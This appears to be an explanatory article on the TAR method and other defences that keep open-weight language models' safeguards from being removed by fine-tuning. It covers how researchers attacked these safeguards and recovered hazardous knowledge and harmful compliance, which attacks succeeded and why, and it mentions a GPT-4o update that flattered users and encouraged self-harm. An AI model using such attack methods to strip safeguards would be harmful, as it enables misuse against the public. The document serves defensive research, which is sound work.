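# The TAR paper, co-authored by Tarun Suresh, and the effort to secure open-weight models

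## Safeguards for open-weight models before TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a method for training large language models so that their safeguards survive retraining by other people. Fifteen researchers published it in August 2024, with Tarun Suresh listed sixth. It concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A safeguard here is anything built into a model to stop it from giving harmful help, such as a trained habit of refusing or the removal of dangerous knowledge. Four earlier methods form the background to TAR, and they were not all designed to solve the same problem.

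### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers. It can check who its customers are, filter what goes in and out, cut off an abuser and replace the model with a better one. None of this works once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working and their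 owners could keep sharing them.

Other forms of control do not solve the problem. Anyone who runs the model can switch off an external filter. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the legal and organisational options in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023) and found each one inadequate. A licence helps only if someone can identify the violator and a court will act. Meta vetted applicants before giving them its Llama model, but the weights still leaked onto file-sharing networks. Henderson and colleagues concluded that developers should assume the weights will eventually get out, and should make the weights themselves as harmless as they can.

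The usual safeguard built into a model's weights is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes a finished model (trains it further on new data) until it declines harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, and this can weaken its refusals even without bad intent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on benign data was enough to do so.

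Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, explain why refusals are so easy to lose by citing earlier studies, which found that safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights and leaves harmful capabilities in place. One of their own experiments fits this explanation. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether an input was harmful. Harmful fine-tuning did not make the classifier more accurate, so the attack had apparently added no new information about harm and had only used what was already in the model. Extra refusal training did not help. A Llama 2 chat model that received it started at 0.05 on their harmfulness score and ended at about 0.75 after every attack they tried, no better than the same model without it.

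Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the job "sufficiently onerous". On this view, tamper resistance is a matter of how much effort an attack takes, and a claim of resistance means little unless readers know which attacks the testers tried and how much effort they spent.

### Representations and a test of hazardous knowledge

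Three of the four methods work on a model's internal representations. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. This list is the text's representation at that layer. In the formulas below, h(x) is the representation of a text x in the model being trained, and h₀(x) is its representation in an unmodified copy of the original model.

Methods of this kind need a forget set, which is text showing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text showing what it should keep. Without a retain set, the easiest way for training to remove expert virology knowledge would be to ruin the model's abilities altogether. Researchers call the procedure unlearning when its purpose is to remove knowledge.

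To judge such a method one has to measure dangerous knowledge, preferably without publishing any. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built a test for this purpose, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25%. (The first release had 4,157 questions, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the announcement by the research nonprofit that led the project.)

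The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and do not ask how to make a weapon. Academics and consultants wrote them about knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed whatever the experts flagged as sensitive. The proxy works only if a model that loses the surrounding knowledge also loses the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues could check part of this because they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology ones, both before and after unlearning. That is reasonable support for the proxy in biology, but it is not evidence about the other two fields.

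Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson and colleagues were early to treat fine-tuning itself as the threat. They wanted a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but gives an attacker no advantage over an untrained network when learning a harmful one. They called this a self-destructing model, though nothing in it is destroyed and its weights are just a poor starting point for learning the harmful task.

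Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, puts an imaginary attacker inside the training process. At each round the attacker takes a copy of the current weights and fine-tunes it on the harmful task for a few steps, a step being one update of the weights. The defender then measures how well the attacker did and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have gone worse. In symbols, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

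D(θ) − average of H(θₖ) over k = 1, …, K

Here θ is the set of weights the defender will release, and θₖ is those weights after k steps of the simulated attack. D is the error on the desired task, and H is the error on the harmful one. Because of the minus sign, the defender gains when the attacker's error stays high. The attacker also learns during training by tuning its learning rate and output layer.

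The team ran a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to recognise a person's profession, and the "harmful" one was to recognise their gender. After 50,000 steps of this training, the researchers let a real attacker search for the best result across 50 fine-tuning attempts. With the blocked model, he did about as well as with a randomly initialised network, at every amount of data they tried. An older technique, which removes information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, made no visible difference. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block the real attacker, even though he took up to 1,000.

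This last result is the most relevant to later work because it suggests that a defender need not simulate an attack at full length. But the team tested gender recognition in a tiny classifier, which is very different from weapons knowledge in a chatbot. The method also requires the defender to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and the team did not test whether a blocked model could still learn a range of new harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues later judged that this family of methods might require too much computation for large language models. TAR was an attempt to make the simulated attacker work at that scale.

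### Changing what the model computes

The WMDP paper came with an unlearning method of its own, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It does away with the simulated attacker. It picks one layer of the model and trains the weights around it so that every hazardous text produces the same meaningless output there:

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

The text x comes from the forget set and y from the retain set. The vector u is a unit vector in a fixed random direction, and the number c scales it. The first term measures how far the representation of a hazardous text is from this arbitrary target. The second measures how far ordinary text has drifted from its original representation, and α sets the weight of that drift. Li and colleagues had begun with a more elaborate version, CUT, which steered representations toward a direction meant to stand for a novice's ignorance. They then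 found that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked because the vector was large enough to push representations of hazardous text far beyond their normal scale.

The forget set for biology consisted of research papers, including those the test questions were based on, and the one for cybersecurity consisted of passages from GitHub, the code-sharing site. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. Their main results are shown below in per cent correct, including scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

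| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell close to guessing, while the average score for general knowledge barely moved. But Zephyr also lost introductory virology knowledge, and its score on the ordinary virology questions in MMLU dropped from 52.4 to 25.9. RMU nonetheless remains a point of comparison, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on it as a main baseline.

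Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models. The company would remove hazardous knowledge from a model just before offering it through an API, so that a customer who got past its refusals would find no such knowledge to extract. The evidence for this use was encouraging but limited. On two sample questions, an automated search for adversarial prompts broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 rounds, while the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500. They also tested the open-weight case with the first version of the method, and reported in an appendix that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost knowledge. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models. The paper's discussion section seems to conflict with this, since it lists open models among those that unlearning protects, but the appendix is the better guide because its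 conclusion rests on an experiment.

Two months later Rosati and colleagues took on the case that RMU had left open. Their method, RepNoise, assumes an attacker who already holds the weights and a defender who can no longer intervene. They asked four things of a defence. It should make harmful fine-tuning slow, leave the model's other abilities alone, work against harmful examples it has not seen, and still let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. The training objective has three parts:

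S + α·N − β·A

S is the model's ordinary error on harmless text, which should stay low. A is its error on harmful text, which should rise, hence the minus sign. N measures how far the representations of harmful text are from pure random noise, and the method applies it at every layer. This noise term separates RepNoise from simpler attempts. Rosati and colleagues found that with S and A alone, the weight changes were concentrated in the last layers, and the stronger attacks restored harmful behaviour completely. With the noise term, the changes spread through the whole network. When they kept the first ten layers from changing during the defence, the protection disappeared, which supports their claim that it depends on how deep the changes go.

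In the team's main tests, which used the same Llama 2 chat model, harmful fine-tuning raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the strength of the attack. With RepNoise, the score never went above 0.13. General test scores fell by at most two points out of 100, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. The defence also held against attacks that used whole categories of harm the team had left out when training the defence.

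All of those categories came from a single dataset, though. When Rosati and colleagues attacked with harmful questions from a different dataset, the defence could fail. They acknowledged this weakness, which is serious because an actual attacker has no reason to use the defender's dataset. They also acknowledged that stronger attacks with careful tuning still got through.

Circuit breakers, the last of the four, answer a different threat. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, some of whom had also worked on RMU, wanted to stop hostile prompts: inputs that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. Defences that train on known tricks tend to miss new ones. Zou and colleagues reasoned that every successful trick has to lead the model into the same kind of internal state, the one from which it writes harmful text, and that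 a defender could block the state and ignore the prompt. Their main technique, representation rerouting, uses this objective:

a·max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + b·‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training thus turns the representation of harmful text until it is perpendicular to its original direction, and the "max" stops training from turning it further. The second term protects harmless text, much as in RMU. Early in training nearly all the weight is on a, but b gradually increases until the two are equal. Unlike RMU, the method has no arbitrary target and no stretching factor to tune. When Zou and colleagues put RMU's loss into their own setup, training failed to converge.

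They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. The average rate across the paper's tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. Scores on standard ability tests dropped by less than 1%, but unnecessary refusals became more common, rising from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 on a sample of ordinary user conversations.

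Some of the attacks in the circuit breakers paper require the weights, since they manipulate the model's inputs or representations directly while it runs, but none of them retrains the model. The designers of circuit breakers neither promised nor tested resistance to fine-tuning, whereas that resistance is the whole purpose of RepNoise. Later re-tests fine-tuned models protected by each method, and a poor score in them counts more heavily against RepNoise. Still, Zou and colleagues invited this harder test to some degree by describing their method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. If that ability were gone, an attacker would have to rebuild it, and fine-tuning is the obvious way to measure how much rebuilding that takes.

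## How TAR works and what its authors measured

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, which scales up the simulated attacker of Henderson and colleagues to an eight-billion-parameter chat model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and changes the defender's objective. The first version was posted on 1 August 2024. The figures below come from the final version, posted on 10 February 2025.

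Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and Mantas Mazeika led the project. Tamirisa wrote most of the code, Bharathi built most of the test attacks, and together they ran all the main experiments. Tarun Suresh had a smaller part. According to the paper's contribution statement, he and Maxwell Lin ran unspecified analysis experiments that Tamirisa and Bharathi had organised. He did not co-author the five-author workshop paper that preceded TAR, *Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs*. Suresh finished his degree at the University of Illinois in December 2025 and is about to start a doctorate at Stanford. His web page gives his field as machine learning and systems. Most of the selected papers there concern code or ways of constraining and checking language model output, and TAR is not on the list.

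### The training procedure

The attacker in the paper has the weights and can change them as he likes, but his computing budget is limited. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude attacks through hostile prompts, and they exclude anyone who could afford a large fraction of the cost of training the model, since he could build his own without safeguards. The defender has to keep the model useful, and safe both before and after the attack.

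Training has two stages. The first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering at all. For hazardous knowledge the team used a method of their own, Random Mapping. Where RMU has one random target at one layer, Random Mapping gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own fixed random vector and works at every layer. It makes this quantity small:

1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))| + C(y)

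Here x is forget-set text, r(x) is the random vector for the given token, and C(y) is the model's ordinary prediction error on retain-set text y.

The second stage makes the safeguard hard to remove. It consists of 750 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. Take a copy of the current weights and let a simulated attacker fine-tune it for 64 steps, usually on forget-set text.
2. Measure the defender's loss on the attacked copy, using forget-set text that the simulated attacker has not trained on.
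3. Work out which change to the weights would lower that loss, and which change would preserve ordinary ability.
4. Apply both changes to the original weights and throw the copy away.

The complete objective is:

λ · (average of R(θ′) over the simulated attacks) + C(y) + ‖h(y) − h₁(y)‖²

R is the defender's loss, which the paper calls the tamper-resistance loss, and θ′ denotes the weights after an attack. The other two terms preserve the model's ordinary abilities. One is again the prediction error on retain-set text, and the other keeps the model's representations of that text close to h₁, their values at the end of the first stage. The number λ sets how much resistance matters relative to usefulness, and the team chose 4 for biology and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry.

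The team simulated six attackers per field, with different data and learning rates. Running many separate attacks in every round would have taken too much computation, so the team reused each one. The weights partway through a 64-step attack are also the end point of a shorter attack, so the defender can measure its loss there too, for example at every fourth step. With this saving, the training ran on eight A100 graphics processors. Sixty-four steps is long by the standards of this research. Booster, another defence of the same period, considers the harm from a single step of fine-tuning, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing such methods.

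### A shortcut through the attack

Step 3 hides a difficulty. The defender measures his loss at the attacked weights θ′ but has to change the original weights θ, so he needs to know how a small change in θ would have altered the result of the whole attack. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate α, the chain rule gives:

exact gradient = (I − αM₁)(I − αM₂) … (I − αM₆₄) · ∇R(θ′)

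I is the identity matrix, and each M is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at one step. For a model with eight billion weights, each M has eight billion rows and eight billion columns. Software can avoid writing it out in full, but carrying the calculation back through 64 steps is still impractical for a model this size.

TAR drops all the factors in brackets and keeps ∇R(θ′). This treats the attack as if it always moved the weights by the same amount, wherever they start. The defender then works out which change would improve the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

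This first-order approximation comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that learn new tasks quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) reported nearly the same performance with and without the second derivatives on an image-recognition test. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) explained why the approximation loses so little. The full and first-order gradients both approximately combine a term that lowers average error with a term that favors weights from which training on one batch of data also helps with another. The second term is half as large in the first-order gradient. But their analysis holds only while the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is small. It also concerns models that should learn quickly, whereas TAR is meant to find a starting point from which the attacker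 learns badly.

A later paper on a rival method, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), puts a bound on the error of such shortcuts when the real attack has T steps and the simulated one has t, with t no larger than T:

relative error ≤ η · [a·T + b·(T − t)] + smaller terms

The learning rate is η, and a and b depend on how sharply the two sides' losses curve. The second part shrinks to zero as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. The first part remains even then, because it comes from ignoring the second derivatives. The actual error may be far below this bound, but the bound suggests why a defender would want longer simulated attacks. Lengthening them takes a lot of computation, because TAR needs a fresh attack for every update.

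The team trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. Versions trained against longer simulated attacks held out longer. The team settled on 64 steps to balance the strength of the defence against the computing power needed.

### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's own loss

Fine-tuning lowers an error called cross-entropy, which is large when a model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Henderson and colleagues aimed to make this error as high as possible, but Tamirisa and colleagues ran into two problems with that goal on a large language model. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge. When they capped it, training produced a model whose error rose sharply in the first steps of the attacker's fine-tuning and then quickly fell again, so a real attacker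 would only have had to keep fine-tuning.

They replaced it with entropy, −Σ p·log p, where the sum runs over every token the model could produce next and p is the probability it gives to each. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its predictions. It does have an upper limit, reached when the model considers all tokens equally likely. For Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, the limit is about 11.76. TAR's defender tries to bring the model close to this limit after the attack. With the new loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps. The team describe their aim as keeping the attacker's error flat at a high value, rather than just raising its starting value.

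They support this choice with an intuition and loss curves, but offer no proof. A weakness that Henderson and colleagues had already found in their two-way classification task may be part of the explanation. A model that gives the wrong label every time has a very high error but still contains the information, and they had to add a correction to stop the attacker from exploiting this. If a model spreads its predictions evenly, the attacker has nothing to reverse. Mazeika (2024), in a talk with the same title as the paper, said the choice of loss mattered a lot, and called it "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models at all.

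In one 1,000-step attack on the biology version of TAR, the attacker's cross-entropy loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an older unlearning method, took under 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which hazardous knowledge returns. Across five repeats of a 1,000-step attack on TAR, each with the training data in a different order, the defence held for 500 steps every time and became erratic after that.

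### Results on hazardous knowledge

For the main test, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each protected model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning in biology and 24 in each of the other two fields. Most attacks ran for 500 steps, and the team repeated each one three times against TAR. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP, in per cent. General accuracy is the MMLU score without the subjects related to the field.

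| Field | No defence | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | General accuracy, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the margin above that level is more informative than the raw score. In biology, the undefended model scored 45.5 points above guessing. After the attacks, TAR scored 10.2 points above it and RMU 39.9. If the undefended margin represents the knowledge to be removed, attackers on average recovered about 22% of it from TAR and 88% from RMU. The same calculation gives 9% for TAR and 92% for RMU in chemistry, and 17% and 80% in cybersecurity. Chemistry and cybersecurity are coarser tests, though, because the undefended model scored only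 about 22 points above guessing in those fields.

The team also adapted the method of Henderson and colleagues to language models, with the cap on the attacker's error. The resulting model scored 50.6% in biology after the attacks, and its general accuracy was 49.1%. Both results were worse than TAR's.

TAR's average of 35.2% in biology obscures how badly the defence failed under some attacks. The model stayed at 30% or below under 18 of the 26 attacks, but reached between 43% and 68% under the other eight. Those eight included both attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The more successful of the two recovered about 95% of the knowledge. An actual attacker would keep the best result of his attempts, so the 68% matters more to him than the average. TAR held up better in the other two fields, with no attack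 getting above 38% in chemistry or 36% in cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varies against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates it had not trained on.

The attacks were also less varied than their total implies. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks used the same collection of text, which the simulated attackers had also used. Two others used a hazardous biology dataset that was not part of TAR's training. TAR withstood both, which is better evidence of its robustness. The team could not find an equally good unseen dataset for the other fields.

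Some of TAR's protection came from training against an attack that had broken earlier versions. The attack combined harmless and hazardous data, and the team added a 64-step version of it to the training. In biology, accuracy after attacks of that type then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The team takes this as a sign that developers can repair specific weaknesses as they find them, though they can do so only before release.

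Removing one stage of TAR at a time shows what each contributes. Random Mapping, the first stage, lowered biology accuracy to 27.3% on its own, but attacks raised it back to 61.6%. The second stage alone gave 35.5% after attacks, about the same as the full method, but 47.3% before them, so a user could get more hazardous knowledge from that model without attacking it. The first stage therefore hides the knowledge from ordinary users, while the second provides nearly all the resistance to attacks.

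### What the protection costs

TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the three fields, while RMU lowered it by less than two in the same tests. Part of TAR's loss comes from the choice of λ. With λ at 1, the biology model kept a general accuracy of 62.5% and scored 39.9% on hazardous knowledge after attacks. Raising λ to 4 lowered the hazardous knowledge score by 4.7 points but also lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points, a poor trade for most users. The 10.6-point average doesn't include any loss of legitimate knowledge in biology, chemistry or computer science, because the team left related subjects out of the measure.

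The second drawback affects people who fine-tune the model for legitimate reasons. When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model's general ability is also low. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that this is the attacker's problem, but they concede that legitimate users must keep forget-set material out of their own data or risk ending up with a poor model. This could be hard in biology, because the forget set included a general biology dataset and text that a language model had labelled as cellular biology. A company adapting the model for laboratory work might well train on similar text.

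Fine-tuning looks more promising for subjects far from the safeguarded one. The team fine-tuned two TAR models on economics. The biology version improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry version improved from 58.6% to 62.8%, and its hazardous knowledge score fell slightly. Economics is only one subject, and without an undefended model trained on the same data, it is impossible to tell whether TAR slowed the learning.

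The authors also acknowledge that they tested only attacks by supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model on example texts, and that larger models would need a version of the procedure that uses less compute. They expect attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

### Refusals

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. The first stage in this case is Llama 3's existing refusal training. In the second stage, which had only 100 rounds, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, and the defender's loss measures whether the model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer afterwards. The team then ran five variations of a fine-tuning attack on each finished model, using a small set of conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and measured the attack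 success rate.

| Model | Base model | Attack success before tampering | Attack success after tampering | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama 3 8B | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| RepNoise | Llama 2 7B | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |

After tampering, the TAR model still answered 63.9% of the harmful requests, 8.6 points fewer than the model with ordinary refusal training. (That figure appears in both of the paper's tables, but the running text has 61.7%.) The comparison with RepNoise is weak because that model started from an older Llama, which could account for the gap. Circuit breakers, which were designed to resist hostile prompts, did worst after tampering.

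Before any tampering, the ranking is almost reversed. The TAR model answered more than twice as many harmful requests as the ordinary model. A developer who adopted TAR would therefore gain modest protection against people who alter the weights, but would make the model easier for everyone else to misuse. Tamirisa and colleagues write that they did not prioritize success before tampering, and suggest combining TAR's second stage with a stronger first safeguard such as circuit breakers.

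## Re-tests of TAR and the narrowing of its claims, 2024 to 2026

Tamirisa and colleagues revised the TAR paper between September 2024 and February 2025 and made its main claim much narrower. In September they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but in February they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". They also assumed a more limited attacker. In September they thought an attacker could reasonably run 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but in February their example was 500.

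| | September 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the biology test | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps, some 5,000 | 500 steps |
| TAR, biology score after attacks | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| TAR, chemistry score after attacks | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| TAR, cybersecurity score after attacks | 29.5% | 28.6% |
| RMU, biology score after attacks | 57.7% | 64.9% |

TAR's average scores barely show how much the claim narrowed, because the attacks also became shorter. But the new set of attacks was not easier overall. RMU scored 31.2% in biology before attack in both versions, and the new attacks raised that score further than the old ones had, so TAR's lead over RMU after attack grew slightly, from 26 points to 30. The revised results still supported TAR's advantage over earlier methods, but not the original claim about how long it could resist attack.

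### Two faults in the original work

The first fault was in the retain data. Tamirisa and colleagues had included a large collection of instructions and replies, and later found that it contained a significant amount of forget-set material. The model was therefore trained both to lose hazardous knowledge and to keep it. Its answers did not show the knowledge when a tester asked in one format, but showed much of it in another. In October 2024 the team released a new biology model, trained in the same way on cleaned data, that did not have this weakness.

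The second fault made the test attacks too similar to the training attacks. Fine-tuning software shuffles the data before use, in an order determined by a number called a seed. A standard software component ignored the seeds the team had chosen and used its own default, so the test attacks presented their data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used during TAR's training.

With the second fault corrected, the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the data. Tamirisa and colleagues then reran their tests, and they still claim that the defence holds for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, whatever the order. They stress that this is far longer than the attacks TAR simulates in training. The parameter-efficient attacks had already beaten TAR in September. The team then expected future work to fix this easily, but by February it had not.

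### The re-test by Qi and colleagues

Outsiders had noticed the effect of data order first. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested the models that the TAR and RepNoise teams had released. Qi and Wei's co-authors included Peter Henderson, who had introduced the simulated attacker in his work on self-destructing models. The researchers chose these two defences because both teams had clearly defined the attacker and what would count as failure. They kept to the original rules, using only fine-tuning, and asked whether small changes in the test would alter the result. For TAR, they studied the biology safeguard, mostly in the corrected October model. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

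Qi and colleagues identified five pitfalls. The simplest is to run an attack only once. The RepNoise team's code did not shuffle the attacker's data, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended one. They did the same with three of TAR's original attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the re-test, the most successful of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. The original scores were within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their runs correctly, but an attacker can run an attack more than once.

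Another pitfall is relying on one piece of software. Both teams had written their own attack code. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used standard program, the attacks were generally more stable and more successful, and RepNoise gave no protection. A third pitfall is testing too few variations. A small change to the training schedule turned an erratic attack on TAR into one that consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

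The remaining two pitfalls concern how testers judge the model. Testers usually score WMDP by presenting a bare question and checking which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. By this measure, the first TAR biology model scored at about chance level. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or another AI model read the full replies, it scored above 45%. This weakness came from the contaminated retain data, and Qi's team confirmed that the October model did not have it.

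Cleaning the retain data closed a gap in the safeguard, but the model could no longer discuss ordinary biology reliably. This is an example of the fifth pitfall, overlooked side effects. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used an older language model to score how odd the replies were, with higher scores meaning less fluent text. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the October model 16.4. Many of the October model's replies were gibberish.

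The damage extended well beyond biology. The table gives results for the October model, in per cent.

| Test | No defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic multiple choice | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 18.8 |

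MMLU, on which the TAR paper's main results rely, shows the smallest loss of the four. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by picking a letter, whereas mathematics and programming require it to write several coherent lines. In the last two rows, the TAR model complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, even though nobody had attacked it, because it had lost part of its refusal training.

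### What the low scores had measured

The re-test also raised doubts about whether TAR had removed hazardous knowledge from the model. If a model has truly lost some knowledge, training it on text without that knowledge should not bring it back. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on retain-set text, which the unlearning procedure was supposed to leave alone, and the model regained most of its score on the hazardous questions. RepNoise failed a similar test, in which fine-tuning on a small set of harmless examples restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful requests. Both safeguards had apparently blocked access to abilities that were still in the weights.

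Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how TAR resisted some attacks. They found that in those attacks the updates to the weights were enormous in the first few steps. They suspect that these updates broke the model and that the attacker spent the rest of the run trying to repair it. The attack with the altered schedule mostly avoided this early disruption, and the attacker's error fell smoothly towards zero.

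Tamirisa and colleagues interpret similar behaviour as success. In one of their attacks, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about the first 200 steps, as their training objective intended. The two accounts are compatible, since a model that spreads its predictions over every possible token is broken. The accounts differ over whether an attacker can avoid the breakage, and Qi and colleagues have the better evidence on that point. But all of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they did not directly test the narrower claim about 500 steps.

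Qi and colleagues also objected to the September paper's headline average over 28 attacks, because only two of those attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the most effective method. They wanted more emphasis on the worst result, but the February paper still leads with an average.

### Rating a safeguard like a safe

Qi and colleagues accept that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, and compare the problem to the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which changes to a model a safeguard should withstand, and for how long. Testers would then have to search thoroughly within those limits, using attacks designed for that defence. TAR would fail such a test if the permitted attacks included parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

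A later paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), expresses much the same idea mathematically. It defines resistance as the time an attack needs:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the average of L(θₜ) is at most ε

Here θ is the released weights and θₜ is the weights after t steps of the attack. L is the attacker's error on the material he wants the model to learn, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as a success. A is the attack protocol, which sets which weights he trains, how he updates them and how he samples his data. The number has no meaning unless A is specified.

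Even this definition averages over the random variation between runs, which mattered in the re-test of TAR. An attacker can run the attack five times and keep the best result, so a practical rating would also need to include the number of attempts allowed. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented at ICLR in 2026, tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, whereas most tests measure them only before and after. That suits a defence like TAR, which can fail partway through an attack.

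Qi and colleagues acknowledge that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions might do better. They also see value in preventing the accidental removal of safeguards. Many people who fine-tune a model do not want to remove its safeguards, and a defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning would help them even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

Theoretical work supports this distinction for at least one class of defences. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines methods that reshape a model's weights to slow further training. These methods can slow an ordinary user's fine-tuning by any chosen amount, which makes accidental loss of safeguards less likely. But the paper proves that they cannot guarantee security, because an attacker who adapts to the defence can undo it with effort that grows only linearly. TAR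 works differently, so the proof does not establish whether it is secure.

### How the methods compare

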